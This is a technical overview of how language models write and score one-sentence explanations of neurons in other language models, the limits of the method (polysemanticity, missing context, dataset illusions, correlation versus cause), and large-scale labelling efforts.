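# The limits of one-sentence neuron explanations, and the longer, conditional and circuit-level alternatives

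## How a one-sentence neuron explanation is made and scored

A neuron explanation is a short text stating what makes one small component of a neural network respond. It is part of interpretability, the field that tries to work out what happens inside trained AI models. Since 2023, researchers have used language models to write these explanations, usually one sentence for each neuron of another language model, because people cannot inspect hundreds of thousands of neurons by hand. One sentence is not enough for many neurons, because some respond to several unrelated things or only in certain contexts, and others matter only through the neurons they work with. Researchers have therefore also tried longer explanations, explanations that depend on context, and explanations of groups of components.

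### Neurons, features and circuits

A language model predicts the next piece of a text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's list separately and contains the neurons.

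Each neuron multiplies the incoming numbers by its own fixed weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function φ:

$$a = \varphi(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d + b)$$

The result is the neuron's activation on that token. Suppose a token is represented by the list (2, −1, 0.5), and the neuron has weights (1, 0, 2) and constant −1. The sum is 2 + 0 + 1 − 1 = 2. If φ keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, the activation is 2. If the sum for another token were −3, the activation would be 0.

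*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) defines a neuron as one coordinate of the list that the MLP produces after its nonlinearity. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) use the same definition in their survey, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, and count a neuron as firing whenever its activation is positive. They add that an MLP typically has four times as many neurons as numbers in its input. GPT-2 XL, the main model in the 2023 work, represents each token with 1,600 numbers, so it has 6,400 neurons in each of its 48 layers, or 307,200 in all.

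According to Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, researchers know the mathematics of a trained network exactly but do not know why it results in the behaviour they see. One obvious plan, which Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes for lay readers, is to feed a network many inputs and note when each neuron fires. A neuron that fired only for dogs would presumably represent "dog".

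Most neurons turned out to be harder to explain. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated things. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of vision-model neurons that fire on both poetry and dice.

The usual explanation for this is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. In a hypothetical layer with two neurons, A and B, dice could activate A alone, tax law could activate B alone, and poetry could activate both at half strength. The two neurons can then represent three features, at least as long as those features rarely occur together. Someone who looked only at A would see it respond to both dice and poetry, although the activations of A and B together distinguish dice from poetry.

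A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network meant to undo this packing. It learns to rewrite an activation vector, meaning a whole layer's state at one token, as the sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. In the invented layer, the dictionary would have three entries, and the SAE would rewrite the activation vector (0.5, 0.5) as "poetry" alone. In 2023 Anthropic reported splitting a real layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary, which *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's account of that work, compares to a knob, with few features giving a coarse view of the model and many giving a finer one. SAEs also have defects, and Feldhus and Kopf cite results in which they did worse than much simpler classifiers. An explanation can describe either a neuron or a feature.

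A circuit is a small subgraph of a model's units and connections that accounts for one behaviour. The best-known example, in GPT-2 small, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Describing a single attention head (one of the separate parts of an attention layer) would not account for this answer, because several groups of heads produce it together. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, others use this to steer attention away from "John", and a last group copies the remaining name to the output.

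### Explain, simulate, score

In May 2023, OpenAI published the method that made one-sentence neuron explanations common. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to write an explanation for every MLP neuron in GPT-2 XL, an already old model with 1.5 billion parameters.

To collect evidence about a neuron, the team first ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 text excerpts and took the 20 on which the neuron fired most strongly, according to *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of class notes on the paper. They chose the strongest excerpts because random ones produced worse explanations. A neuron doesn't fire on most text, so a random excerpt usually contains little to explain.

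GPT-4, acting as the explainer, then receives excerpts from this set, token by token, with the neuron's activation beside each token. The activations are on a scale from 0 to 10, which loses some precision, as Feldhus and Kopf point out. GPT-4 uses the excerpts and activations to write a short explanation of what the neuron fires on.

A plausible explanation can be wrong, so the next step uses it to make predictions. Another instance of GPT-4, called the simulator, receives the explanation and a piece of text, but not the real activations. For each token, it predicts how strongly a neuron that matched the explanation would fire.

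The last step compares the two series. With *a* for the real activations, *s* for the simulated ones, and a bar for the average over all tokens, the simulation score is the ordinary correlation coefficient:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(s_i-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2\;\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}}$$

A score of 1 means the two series rise and fall together perfectly. A score of 0 means the sentence gives no help that linear correlation can measure.

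Bills and colleagues found a neuron that was nicknamed "don't stop". EleutherAI, a research group that later built its own explanation software, uses a unit of this kind to show how explanations go wrong. The unit activates on "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". The numbers below are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| | Don't | stop | at | the | stop | sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
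| Real activation | 1 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Simulated from "the word 'stop'" | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Simulated from "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The real activations average 2, so their deviations from the average are −1, 7, −1, −2, −1 and −2, and the squares add up to 60. The first simulated series averages 3. Its deviations are −3, 6, −3, −3, 6 and −3, with squares adding up to 108. Multiplying the two sets of deviations token by token and adding the results gives 54. The score is 54 / √(60 × 108), or about 0.67.

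The second explanation scores higher. Its series averages 1.5, its squared deviations add up to 67.5, and the products add up to 63, so the score is 63 / √(60 × 67.5), or about 0.99.

Correlation ignores scale, so if the simulator had predicted 4 instead of 9 in the last row, the score would still be 0.99. The score also depends on the text chosen. The broad explanation loses points only because the text happens to contain a second "stop". On the first four words, the two explanations lead to identical predictions and scores. EleutherAI describes simulation scoring as biased toward recall for this sort of reason. Recall is the share of real firings that an explanation covers, and precision is the share of predicted firings that really occur. The broad explanation, "the word 'stop'", has perfect recall but poor precision.

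The score therefore depends heavily on which text is used to compute it. Many neurons hardly fire on random text, which makes the correlation hard to estimate, so Bills and colleagues also reported a "top-and-random" score, computed on a mixture of strongly activating and random excerpts. Atkinson and Feucht read this as a test of the method on the assumption that someone will eventually solve polysemanticity. The mixture is generous to incomplete explanations. If a neuron fires strongly for dice and weakly for poetry, its strongest excerpts will be about dice, and a sentence that mentions only dice can score well.

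The correlation is itself a stand-in for a more demanding test, ablation scoring. Ablation in general means replacing a unit's activation with zero or with its average, to see what changes. Here the researchers put the simulated activations into GPT-2 XL in place of the real ones and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved. They then did the same with the neuron fixed at its average activation. With *D* for the size of the shift, averaged over tokens and texts, the score is

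$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{simulated}}}{D_{\text{average}}}$$

*D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. If the simulated activations shift the output by 0.002 and the average shifts it by 0.010, the explanation scores 0.8. An explanation that does no better than the average scores 0. This score measures whether the explanation captures what the neuron contributes to the model's predictions, which correlation with the input text cannot measure. It also takes a lot of compute, and the team mostly used correlation after finding it a reasonable proxy.

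Since GPT-4 both wrote and read the explanations, a sentence might in principle carry information that another copy of GPT-4 could use but a person could not. When the team had human judges compare explanations, the judges preferred the ones with higher scores.

### What the 2023 experiment found

OpenAI released explanations and scores for all 307,200 neurons. Just over 1,000 of the explanations scored 0.8 or more, about one in 300. OpenAI said that the vast majority scored poorly and that most of the well-explained neurons were "not very interesting".

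Other accounts of the same experiment give larger numbers because they use a lower threshold. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* counts 5,203 neurons whose explanations captured more than half of the variance in activation. The share of variance captured is the square of the correlation, so this threshold corresponds to a score of about 0.71. These neurons are 1.7% of the total, a figure that journalists still quote. Even the highest-scoring explanations are doubtful, since *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50 among the top 0.6%.

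Neurons in later layers scored lower than neurons in earlier ones, and scores fell steeply as the explained model grew. Using stronger models to write the explanations raised scores slowly, but GPT-4 still wrote worse explanations than people did. GPT-4 was also worse than people at simulating a neuron's activations from an explanation, so some low scores may reflect poor simulation rather than a bad explanation.

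For comparison, the team built a lookup table that stores a neuron's average activation for each token and ignores the surrounding text. Dan Mossing, a coauthor, compared neurons against token-based baselines like this one and found some of the less trivial neurons, including ones for similes. Steven Bills found a "pattern break" neuron and others that depend on context.

The researchers tried several ways of raising the scores. In one, called revision, GPT-4 proposes possible counterexamples to its own explanation, GPT-2 XL runs on them, and GPT-4 rewrites the explanation based on the new activations. For the invented neuron above, GPT-4 might propose "the bus stop was empty", find that the neuron doesn't activate, and narrow the explanation "the word 'stop'" accordingly. Leo Gao, a co-author, had noticed early on that the explanations were too broad, a fault that revision is suited to correcting.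 OpenAI reports that revision raised scores but doesn't give the size of the gain in its announcement.

Another experiment kept the one-sentence format but explained directions in a layer's activation space, meaning weighted combinations of its neurons, instead of single neurons. GPT-4 explained a random direction, and the researchers then adjusted the weights so that the direction's activations agreed better with the simulated ones. They repeated this cycle. In layer 10, the resulting directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's ordinary neurons. Some of this gain comes from the procedure itself, which searches for directions that a short sentence can describe. The result still shows that such directions exist in the layer and that the explainer and simulator can handle them.

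These results are for a small model and a 2023 explainer, and one of the researchers has since revised his view of the neurons. Nick Cammarata, now at the startup Goodfire, re-examined GPT-2 XL with current AI tools. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he estimated in October 2026 that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have just one main meaning. That figure is hard to compare with the earlier 1.7%, which was the share of sentences that passed a numerical threshold, because a neuron can have one main meaning even if its sentence predicts its activations badly. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does.

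### The limits OpenAI stated

The first limitation listed in OpenAI's announcement is that the team focused on short explanations, while neurons "may have very complex behavior that is impossible to describe succinctly". A neuron might represent many distinct concepts, or a single concept that people have no word for.

Another limitation is that the explanations cover only what goes into a neuron. OpenAI's example is a neuron that activates on periods. It could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or adding one to a running count of sentences. "Fires on periods" would be true and get the same simulation score in both cases, even though the neuron has a different function in each.

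The team also did not explain the mechanism that makes a neuron fire. Their explanations describe a correlation observed in one body of text, so an explanation that scores well could fail badly on a different kind of text. This matters because OpenAI wanted to use the method to find safety problems in its largest models before and after release. The company conceded that the method was still far from revealing behaviour such as dishonesty. The method was also expensive to run, since every neuron needs its own explanation and simulations.

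The announcement includes only one of the three alternatives to the short sentence. OpenAI wanted eventually to find and explain entire circuits automatically, with neurons and attention heads working together. It did not propose longer explanations, even though the first limitation it listed is an obvious argument for them, or explanations that change with the context. Revision can add a condition to a sentence, as in "'stop' after 'don't'", but the result is still one sentence meant to hold everywhere. OpenAI's most general goal in the announcement was to have models "form, test, and iterate on fully general hypotheses" as a human researcher would, which leaves the form of the explanation open.

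### The same format in 2026

Researchers have also used the one-sentence format on models other than GPT-2. Feldhus and Kopf list eleven studies that score descriptions by simulator correlation, on models including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2. They observe that most methods for describing neurons still give each neuron a single description. Much of the later work applies the procedure to SAE features.

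*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues, 2026) studies models that take both images and text. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, receives up to five samples that strongly activate a unit and has to explain what the unit responds to. The answer must be "one concise sentence" in lower case that completes the phrase "this neuron activates for ...", and it must be specific and free of hedging. The prompt still uses the 2023 term "individual neurons", although the units are SAE features.

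The scoring is simpler than in 2023. GPT-4o-mini receives the sentence along with fresh samples, some that activate the feature and some drawn at random, and marks each as a match or not. The score is F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high. One feature was described as activating for "facing direction relations" and another for "beside or next to relations between objects", and both scored 0.8. This yes-or-no test does not check whether the sentence predicts how strongly a feature fires, or on which token. Batra and colleagues reviewed the labels lightly by hand and treat them as a qualitative check on their other experiments, in which they remove features from the model and measure what it can no longer do.

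## Where one sentence goes wrong

A one-sentence explanation of a neuron can fail in at least four ways. The neuron may have several unrelated triggers, of which the sentence names only one. It may respond to a trigger only in certain contexts that the sentence omits. The sentence may fit the neuron's strongest activations but not its weaker ones, or may fit one kind of text but not another. Or the sentence may name something that tends to be present when the neuron fires but doesn't cause it to fire. A longer explanation would fix some of these faults but not all.

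### Several unrelated triggers

In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) show that one neuron in the last layer of DINOv2, an image model, responds to dogs, violins and oceans. These triggers might share a theme that nobody has spotted. To separate the triggers, Bağcı and colleagues compute how much each unit in the previous layer contributed to each strong activation, then group the activations with similar contributions. If dogs and violins reach the neuron through different units, they are probably separate triggers. This relies on the assumption, common in earlier work, that a model uses different routes for different concepts.

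*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, by Jing Huang, Atticus Geiger and colleagues, documents similar cases in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 explained one neuron as responding to reflexive pronouns, but the neuron also fired in a sentence about twisting a doorknob. Another, supposedly for colour words, fired in a sentence about a woman opening a bakery. Huang and colleagues read 100 explanations that had missed some of a neuron's triggers. In most cases, the missed inputs were unrelated to the explanation but formed a coherent concept of their own.

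Estimates of how many triggers a neuron has depend on how researchers count them. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2020 study that found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small language model. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) had language models describe each neuron's strongest excerpts, break the description into single conditions and cluster those by meaning. They counted 2.2 to 2.5 meanings per neuron in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B, and 4.5 to 5.5 in Llama 3.1 8B. What counts as one meaning depends on the clustering, so the gap between the models may not mean much. Many descriptions of SAE features also mix several concepts, according to *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025).

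### What the score does with two triggers

Suppose a neuron fires on 3% of tokens. Trigger A makes up 2% of all tokens, and an unrelated trigger B makes up the other 1%. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the activation is 1 when the neuron fires and 0 otherwise, and that the simulator follows the explanation exactly.

Write *q* for the share of tokens on which the neuron fires, *p* for the share on which the explanation predicts firing, and *r* for the share on which both happen. The simulation score is a correlation, and for two series of zeros and ones the correlation is

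$$\rho = \frac{r - pq}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}}$$

A sentence that names only A predicts firing on 2% of tokens, and the neuron does fire on all of them. So *p* and *r* are both 0.02, *q* is 0.03, and the numerator is 0.02 − 0.02 × 0.03, or 0.02 × 0.97:

$$\rho_A = \frac{0.02 \times 0.97}{\sqrt{0.02 \times 0.98 \times 0.03 \times 0.97}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.02 \times 0.97}{0.03 \times 0.98}} \approx 0.81$$

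Now take a vague sentence that covers both triggers but matches 10% of all tokens. Here *p* is 0.10 and *r* is 0.03, so the numerator is 0.03 − 0.10 × 0.03, or 0.03 × 0.90:

$$\rho_{\text{vague}} = \frac{0.03 \times 0.90}{\sqrt{0.10 \times 0.90 \times 0.03 \times 0.97}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.03 \times 0.90}{0.10 \times 0.97}} \approx 0.53$$

The sentence that omits B scores above 0.8, the level at which OpenAI considered a neuron well explained. A sentence can therefore score highly while missing a second meaning, here one responsible for a third of the neuron's firings. The incomplete sentence also scores higher than the vague one. Even a sentence that names only B, and so misses two thirds of the firings, gets 0.57.

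When triggers are this rare, the score is close to the square root of recall for a sentence that is too narrow, and to the square root of precision for one that is too broad. The sentence about A scores higher because its recall is two thirds, while the vague sentence's precision is only three tenths. The vague sentence would have to match no more than about 4.5% of tokens to score as well. Favoring the narrow sentence is sensible for someone who wants predictions, since seven in ten of the vague sentence's predictions are false, but it misleads someone who wants to know everything the neuron responds to.

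The ranking also depends on the test text. The figures above are for text drawn evenly from everything the model might read, whereas the top-and-random score adds many strong activations. Suppose half of the test tokens activate the neuron, with A and B in their usual proportion, and the other half are chosen at random. The sentence about A then scores 0.70 and the vague one 0.93. If B activated the neuron more weakly than A, the strongest tokens would all be A, and the sentence about A, though incomplete, would again rank first, with a score of at least 0.99.

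Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, found a similar leniency towards broad explanations when they tested scoring methods on real neurons. They took the set of inputs that fit a good explanation, doubled it by adding random inputs, and checked whether the score fell. Correlation on evenly sampled inputs fell for 99.9% of neurons, but correlation on a top-and-random sample fell for only about 60%. When they instead removed half of the fitting inputs, the evenly sampled score fell for 99.4% of neurons and the top-and-random score for 88%.

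An evenly sampled correlation falls only slightly when an explanation misses one of a neuron's triggers. A reader can't tell from a score of 0.81 alone whether the explanation leaves out a meaning or is slightly wrong everywhere.

### A missing context

GPT-4 explained one GPT-2 XL neuron as "days of the week". Huang and colleagues noticed that when the neuron failed to fire on the name of a day, the name did not follow the preposition "on". The neuron also fired consistently on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed "on". The explanation is therefore both too broad and too narrow, and a simulator that relied on it would predict some activations that don't occur and miss others that do.

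Oikarinen and colleagues treat a missing context as a case of an explanation that is too general, such as "bird" for a neuron that responds only to flying birds. The 2023 scoring method is bad at catching this. Huang and colleagues illustrate why with a hypothetical neuron that fires only on "2000", and an explanation that reads "year 2000 and 2001". Half of what the explanation claims is false. The score, however, comes from ten excerpts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five random ones, and in practice only a random excerpt that contains "2001" would expose the mistake. If one excerpt in a thousand contains it, the chance of finding at least one among the five is

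$$1 - 0.999^5 \approx 0.005$$

In the other 99.5% of cases, the half-wrong explanation can get a perfect score. Drawing more random excerpts helps only slowly. Searching for "2001" on purpose is much more efficient, but the tester must first think of what the explanation might wrongly include.

### Strong activations and familiar text

Two years before OpenAI's experiment, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues at Google, 2021) showed that a clear pattern in a neuron's strongest examples can disappear on other text. The researchers studied BERT, an older language model whose final layer represents a whole sentence with 768 numbers. They treated each of these numbers as a neuron, whereas OpenAI studied MLP neurons.

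"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" reports the results of running BERT on 624,712 sentences from four collections: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, other Wikipedia text, and online novels. In the Quora collection, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly asked about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering dataset, they were historical statements that began with a date. In the novels, they described characters taking things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. A one-sentence explanation based on any one of these three collections would have been wrong for the other two.

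Annotators read sets of ten sentences and judged whether the sentences in each set had something in common. Some sets held the sentences from one of four collections that activated a neuron most strongly, and others held random sentences. The annotators knew which collection a set came from, but not which kind of set it was. Two annotators both found a pattern for 80% of the neurons, but for only 14% of the random sets. But across the four collections, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

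The annotators did just as well with random directions, which are arbitrary weighted combinations of the 768 numbers, finding patterns for 82% of them. A coherent set of top examples is therefore poor evidence that a neuron is a meaningful unit, since most random directions in BERT's final layer also yield one.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three sources. Each collection occupies its own region of BERT's space, so the most strongly activating sentences from each collection come from different regions. Similar sentences also lie close together within a region, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction are likely to be neighbours and to share a topic. Finally, people see patterns that aren't there, and some people do so much more readily than others.

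One-sentence explanations can also miss weaker activations. When the team compared a neuron's ten strongest activations in one collection with its ten strongest in another, the two ranges overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other 62% of cases, all ten from one collection were weaker than all ten from the other. An explanation built from the pooled top examples would leave out the weaker collection.

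BERT is an old model, and the annotation study covered only 25 neurons and 33 random directions. The team also found some directions that kept their meaning in all four collections. In about 2% of neuron-word pairs, the word became steadily more or less frequent along the neuron's scale in every collection. They recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. Scoring on held-back excerpts, as OpenAI did, is no substitute if the excerpts all come from the same collection. Liu and colleagues at least mix two sources, chatbot conversations and web pages.

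### A correlation mistaken for a cause

OpenAI's team found a neuron in GPT-2 XL that fired on text about Canada. Jan Leike, a co-author of the work who then co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, told Daniel Filan in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (July 2023) that the team had observed only a correlation. Texts about Canada have other things in common, such as ice hockey and cold weather, and the neuron could be responding to any of these.

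Leike described how to check whether a neuron responds specifically to Canada. Someone would have to write texts about Canada and see whether the neuron fires on all of them, and write others on related or similar-sounding subjects, on which it should not fire. They could also edit a text that activates the neuron and see whether it stops firing. For example, a true Canada neuron should fire on a sentence about Ottawa's tax rules but not on one about Swedish ice hockey, and it should stop firing when "Toronto" is replaced with "Chicago".

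Huang and colleagues ran this kind of editing test on another neuron, which GPT-4 had explained as "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". They wrote pairs of sentences that differed in one word, such as "The pandemic had a negligible impact on the economy" and the same sentence with "drastic". If the explanation were right, the neuron would fire only on the first sentence of each pair, but its activations on the two groups were much alike. The excerpts that activated the neuron most were presumably about small changes, but smallness wasn't what made it fire.

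Editing the input shows what makes a neuron fire, but a claim about how that firing affects the model's output needs a separate causal test. Saphra and Wiegreffe's history of the field, *Mechanistic?* (2024), distinguishes several meanings of "mechanistic interpretability". The strictest requires a causal mechanism inside the model and excludes research that only correlates activations with inputs. By that standard, a one-sentence explanation supported only by a simulation score doesn't count as mechanistic interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe add that many earlier studies of single neurons in language models checked their findings by intervening on the neurons.

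### Two tests of the highest-scoring explanations

Huang and colleagues tested both what the neurons respond to and what they do. For the first test, they drew 300 neurons at random from those with a simulation score of at least 0.8. They counted about 1,700 such neurons, while OpenAI announced "over 1,000".

The first test takes an explanation literally. If *S* is the set of words and phrases that fit the explanation, the explanation claims that for every input *x*,

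$$a(x) > 0 \iff x \in S$$

The team tested whether each neuron fires on all of the inputs its explanation describes and on nothing else. For the first part, they had GPT-3.5, a smaller OpenAI model, list 20 words or phrases that fit each explanation and put each into a sentence. For the second, they searched a large body of text for passages on which the neuron fired, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the explanation covered them. They checked the generated sentences by hand and found more than 95% valid.

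Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50, with a mean F1 score of 0.56. Explanations paired with random neurons scored zero, so GPT-4's sentences do contain real information. But the correlation between simulation score and F1 score within this group was −0.1, so above 0.8, a higher simulation score apparently does not indicate greater accuracy on this test. Explanations about the form of words, such as their spelling, were more precise than the rest (0.78 compared with 0.62).

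The test counts any activation above zero as firing, so a sentence that perfectly describes a neuron's strong activations still loses points for every faint one. A higher threshold might have given better results, but it would not have helped the sentence about small changes, because that neuron responded just as strongly to big changes.

The second test checks whether the neurons represent the concept in a form that the model uses. The researchers give GPT-2 XL the prompt "The year after 2000 is" and record the activation of a neuron whose explanation mentions years. They then give the model "The year after 2023 is" and replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one. If the model relies on this neuron for the year, its answer should change from 2024 to 2001.

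The researchers did this for six concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations, which together account for 80,000 of GPT-4's explanations. They chose two tasks for each concept, such as naming a country's capital, and used only examples that the model already got right. Since one neuron might not be enough, they swapped groups of neurons of increasing size, up to all the MLP neurons at the chosen location. They picked the groups by how well GPT-4's explanations scored, by how closely the neurons' activations tracked the concept in the test inputs, or at random.

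Editing groups of neurons chosen using GPT-4's explanations had about as much effect as editing random groups. Numbers were the only concept for which the explanations did better than random, and even there, neurons selected because they tracked the concept had a far larger effect. The comparison is slightly unfair to GPT-4, because the tracking method had access to the test inputs. But it shows that better choices existed, so the weak results are partly due to the explanations.

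Explaining neurons one at a time is also part of the problem. The team found no task in which changing one neuron changed the answer. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best tracked a concept produced 80% of the effect, but that is still 1,280 neurons.

These results led Huang and colleagues to doubt that neurons are the right thing to explain, since a concept may be spread over many of them. They have more hope for explanations of groups of neurons. They also doubt that natural language is the right medium. One explanation reads "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which doesn't make clear whether the neuron also fires on question marks. More than 30% of the 2023 explanations contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which could mean ingredients for pizza or Italian food in general. In conversation, people can clear up such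 ambiguity by asking what the speaker meant, but readers of a stored explanation can't. A stricter subset of English might help, but readers would need training to interpret it, and the team suggests that a programming language might then be the better choice.

### How much of this is due to brevity

A defender of short explanations could argue that many of these sentences failed because they were poorly chosen, not because they were short. The single phrase "words for how large or important something is" would cover both negligible and drastic impacts, and "names that follow 'on'" would be more accurate than "days of the week". GPT-4 missed both phrases in 2023, when people still wrote better explanations than it did in the same format.

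Later results support this in part. Liu and colleagues had a model revise each explanation over several rounds, using the scores of earlier versions. This raised scores by about 0.05 to 0.10, for example from 0.52 to 0.62 in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, and most of the gain came within five rounds. The number of meanings per neuron stayed the same, so the gain came from the wording. More specific wording can also be longer, so this is an imperfect test of brevity. *FADE* (2025) likewise reports better descriptions when the explainer is a larger model and receives more examples.

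Other failures come from the choice of examples. An explainer that is given only the strongest excerpts from one collection has no evidence about weaker triggers or other kinds of text, however long its explanation is. Scoring has the same weakness, and better sampling would correct much of it. Oikarinen and colleagues compared metrics on neurons whose function they already knew. Evenly sampled correlation picked out the right explanations better than any other metric they tried, scoring 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for the top-and-random version.

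The reply has limits. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes an alternative to sentence explanations called neuron graphs, which researchers build by extracting and compressing the text that strongly activates a neuron. The graphs' precision and recall also fall from the early layers to the later ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, the rewritten explanations still scored only 0.39 to 0.52, although each had to cover just one of a neuron's meanings.

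The one-sentence limit matters most for neurons with many unrelated triggers. The invented neuron still fits in one sentence, "A or B", which would score a perfect 1. But a Llama neuron with five meanings would need five unrelated clauses, each with its own conditions, and that sentence would effectively be a list.

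## The case for keeping short labels

Supporters of short labels can accept most of these criticisms, because they mainly want labels for finding units. A label works like an entry in a book's index, which leads a reader to the right page but doesn't replace reading it. A list of five meanings might describe a Llama neuron better, but anyone faced with millions of units must first decide which to examine. EleutherAI proposes dividing the work this way, mapping a model's features with methods that need little compute and then studying the interesting ones with methods that need more.

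### Searching millions of units

Neuronpedia, a public website for looking up the internal units of language models, lets users search over 50 million features and other directions. The search compares the meaning of a query with that of each label, so "lying" could find a feature labelled "false statements to the police". Google's PAIR research group used labels to map 16,384 features of the company's Gemma model. Visitors can search the map or point at a feature to read its label. A language model named the clusters of features.

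An index can be useful even if many of its entries are wrong. Suppose a model has a million features and 100 of them concern some subject. The subject appears in the labels of 70 of those 100 and, by mistake, in the labels of one in 10,000 of the others, which adds about 100 false hits. A search then returns about 170 features, few enough for a researcher to test each one. Testing the false hits takes some time, but the 30 missing features are a worse problem because the researcher doesn't know they exist.

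Users can also search without labels. Neuronpedia can run a user's own text through a model and list the features that fire most strongly. This avoids errors in the labels, but the user must already have a text that activates the right feature, and labels still make the results easier to read.

### How Transluce labelled every neuron in a model

In October 2024 the research organisation Transluce released short descriptions of all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model from Meta. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) used OpenAI's method of explaining and simulating, but generated many candidate descriptions for each neuron and kept the best.

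They first ran Llama on chatbot conversations and web pages and collected the excerpts where each neuron's activations were highest. Neurons in this model can also have strongly negative activations, so they collected a second set of excerpts for those and described the positive and negative sides separately. One neuron had its highest activations on phrases such as "east coast" and its lowest on mentions of places in the Pacific Northwest.

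GPT-4o-mini then wrote candidate descriptions from 10 to 20 excerpts in which the most active tokens were marked. The team varied the excerpts and the worked example in the prompt to make the candidates differ. Their quality varied a lot. For one neuron with five candidates, the best description, which named word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", scored 0.86. The other four, including "specific terms related to technical information", scored 0.28 or less.

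Choi and colleagues ranked the candidates by how well a simulator could use them to predict the neuron's activations on 20 new excerpts with strong activations and five random ones. Prompting a large model for every candidate would have been too slow, so they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to predict the activations directly. They needed good descriptions to train it on but could not yet tell which were good, so they trained a first simulator on randomly chosen candidates, used it to pick the best candidate for each neuron, and trained a second simulator on those.

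The last step was distillation, which means training a model to reproduce the results of a procedure that takes more computation. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the best of 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons. The distilled model scored as well with 50 attempts as the original would have with about 150. It wrote 25 candidates for each side of every neuron in the database, and the team used the simulator to choose among them. The team then distilled this model into an 8-billion-parameter Llama, which scored slightly higher.

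One of the study's researchers, who had scored best among four human experts, described 100 random neurons from the same excerpts. On new text, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the human ones 0.55. The simulator had been trained on similar automatic descriptions, which may have given them an advantage. With an ordinary Llama 70B as simulator, the scores were 0.38 and 0.34. The explainer also had 25 attempts per neuron, while the human made about three. The automatic labels are therefore about as good as an expert's on a test made up mostly of strong activations.

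The whole database cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron. The human annotator took 3.6 minutes per neuron, so describing just one side of every neuron would have taken about 27,500 hours.

### Labelling SAE features by the million

SAEs can have millions of features, so labels for them must be cheaper still. In 2024 EleutherAI estimated that its software could label 1.5 million GPT-2 features for $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version of this software. In that version, Llama 3.1 70B reads 40 short excerpts that activate a feature and writes a label, which costs $200 per million features.

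Paulo and colleagues looked for cheaper tests because simulation would cost far more than writing the labels. Each feature is inactive in more than 99.99% of contexts, so whether it fires matters more than how strongly. They therefore prefer yes-or-no tests like that of Batra and colleagues. In detection, a language model uses the label to decide whether the feature fires anywhere in an excerpt. In fuzzing, some tokens in the excerpt are marked, and the model decides whether the marks fit the label. A label that names the right words but leaves out the context can do well on fuzzing but worse on detection.

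Two other tests score a label without asking a model to judge it. Embedding scoring uses a small model to measure whether the label is closer in meaning to excerpts that activate the feature than to other excerpts. Surprisal scoring measures whether a language model predicts the activating text better when given the label.

The costs below assume 100 excerpts per feature and Llama 70B as the judge for every test except embedding. The last column compares each test with human ratings of how well 81 labels fit the text.

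| Test | Cost per 100,000 features | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.69 |
| Simulation | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | not given | 0.34 |
| Embedding | $50 | 0.32 |

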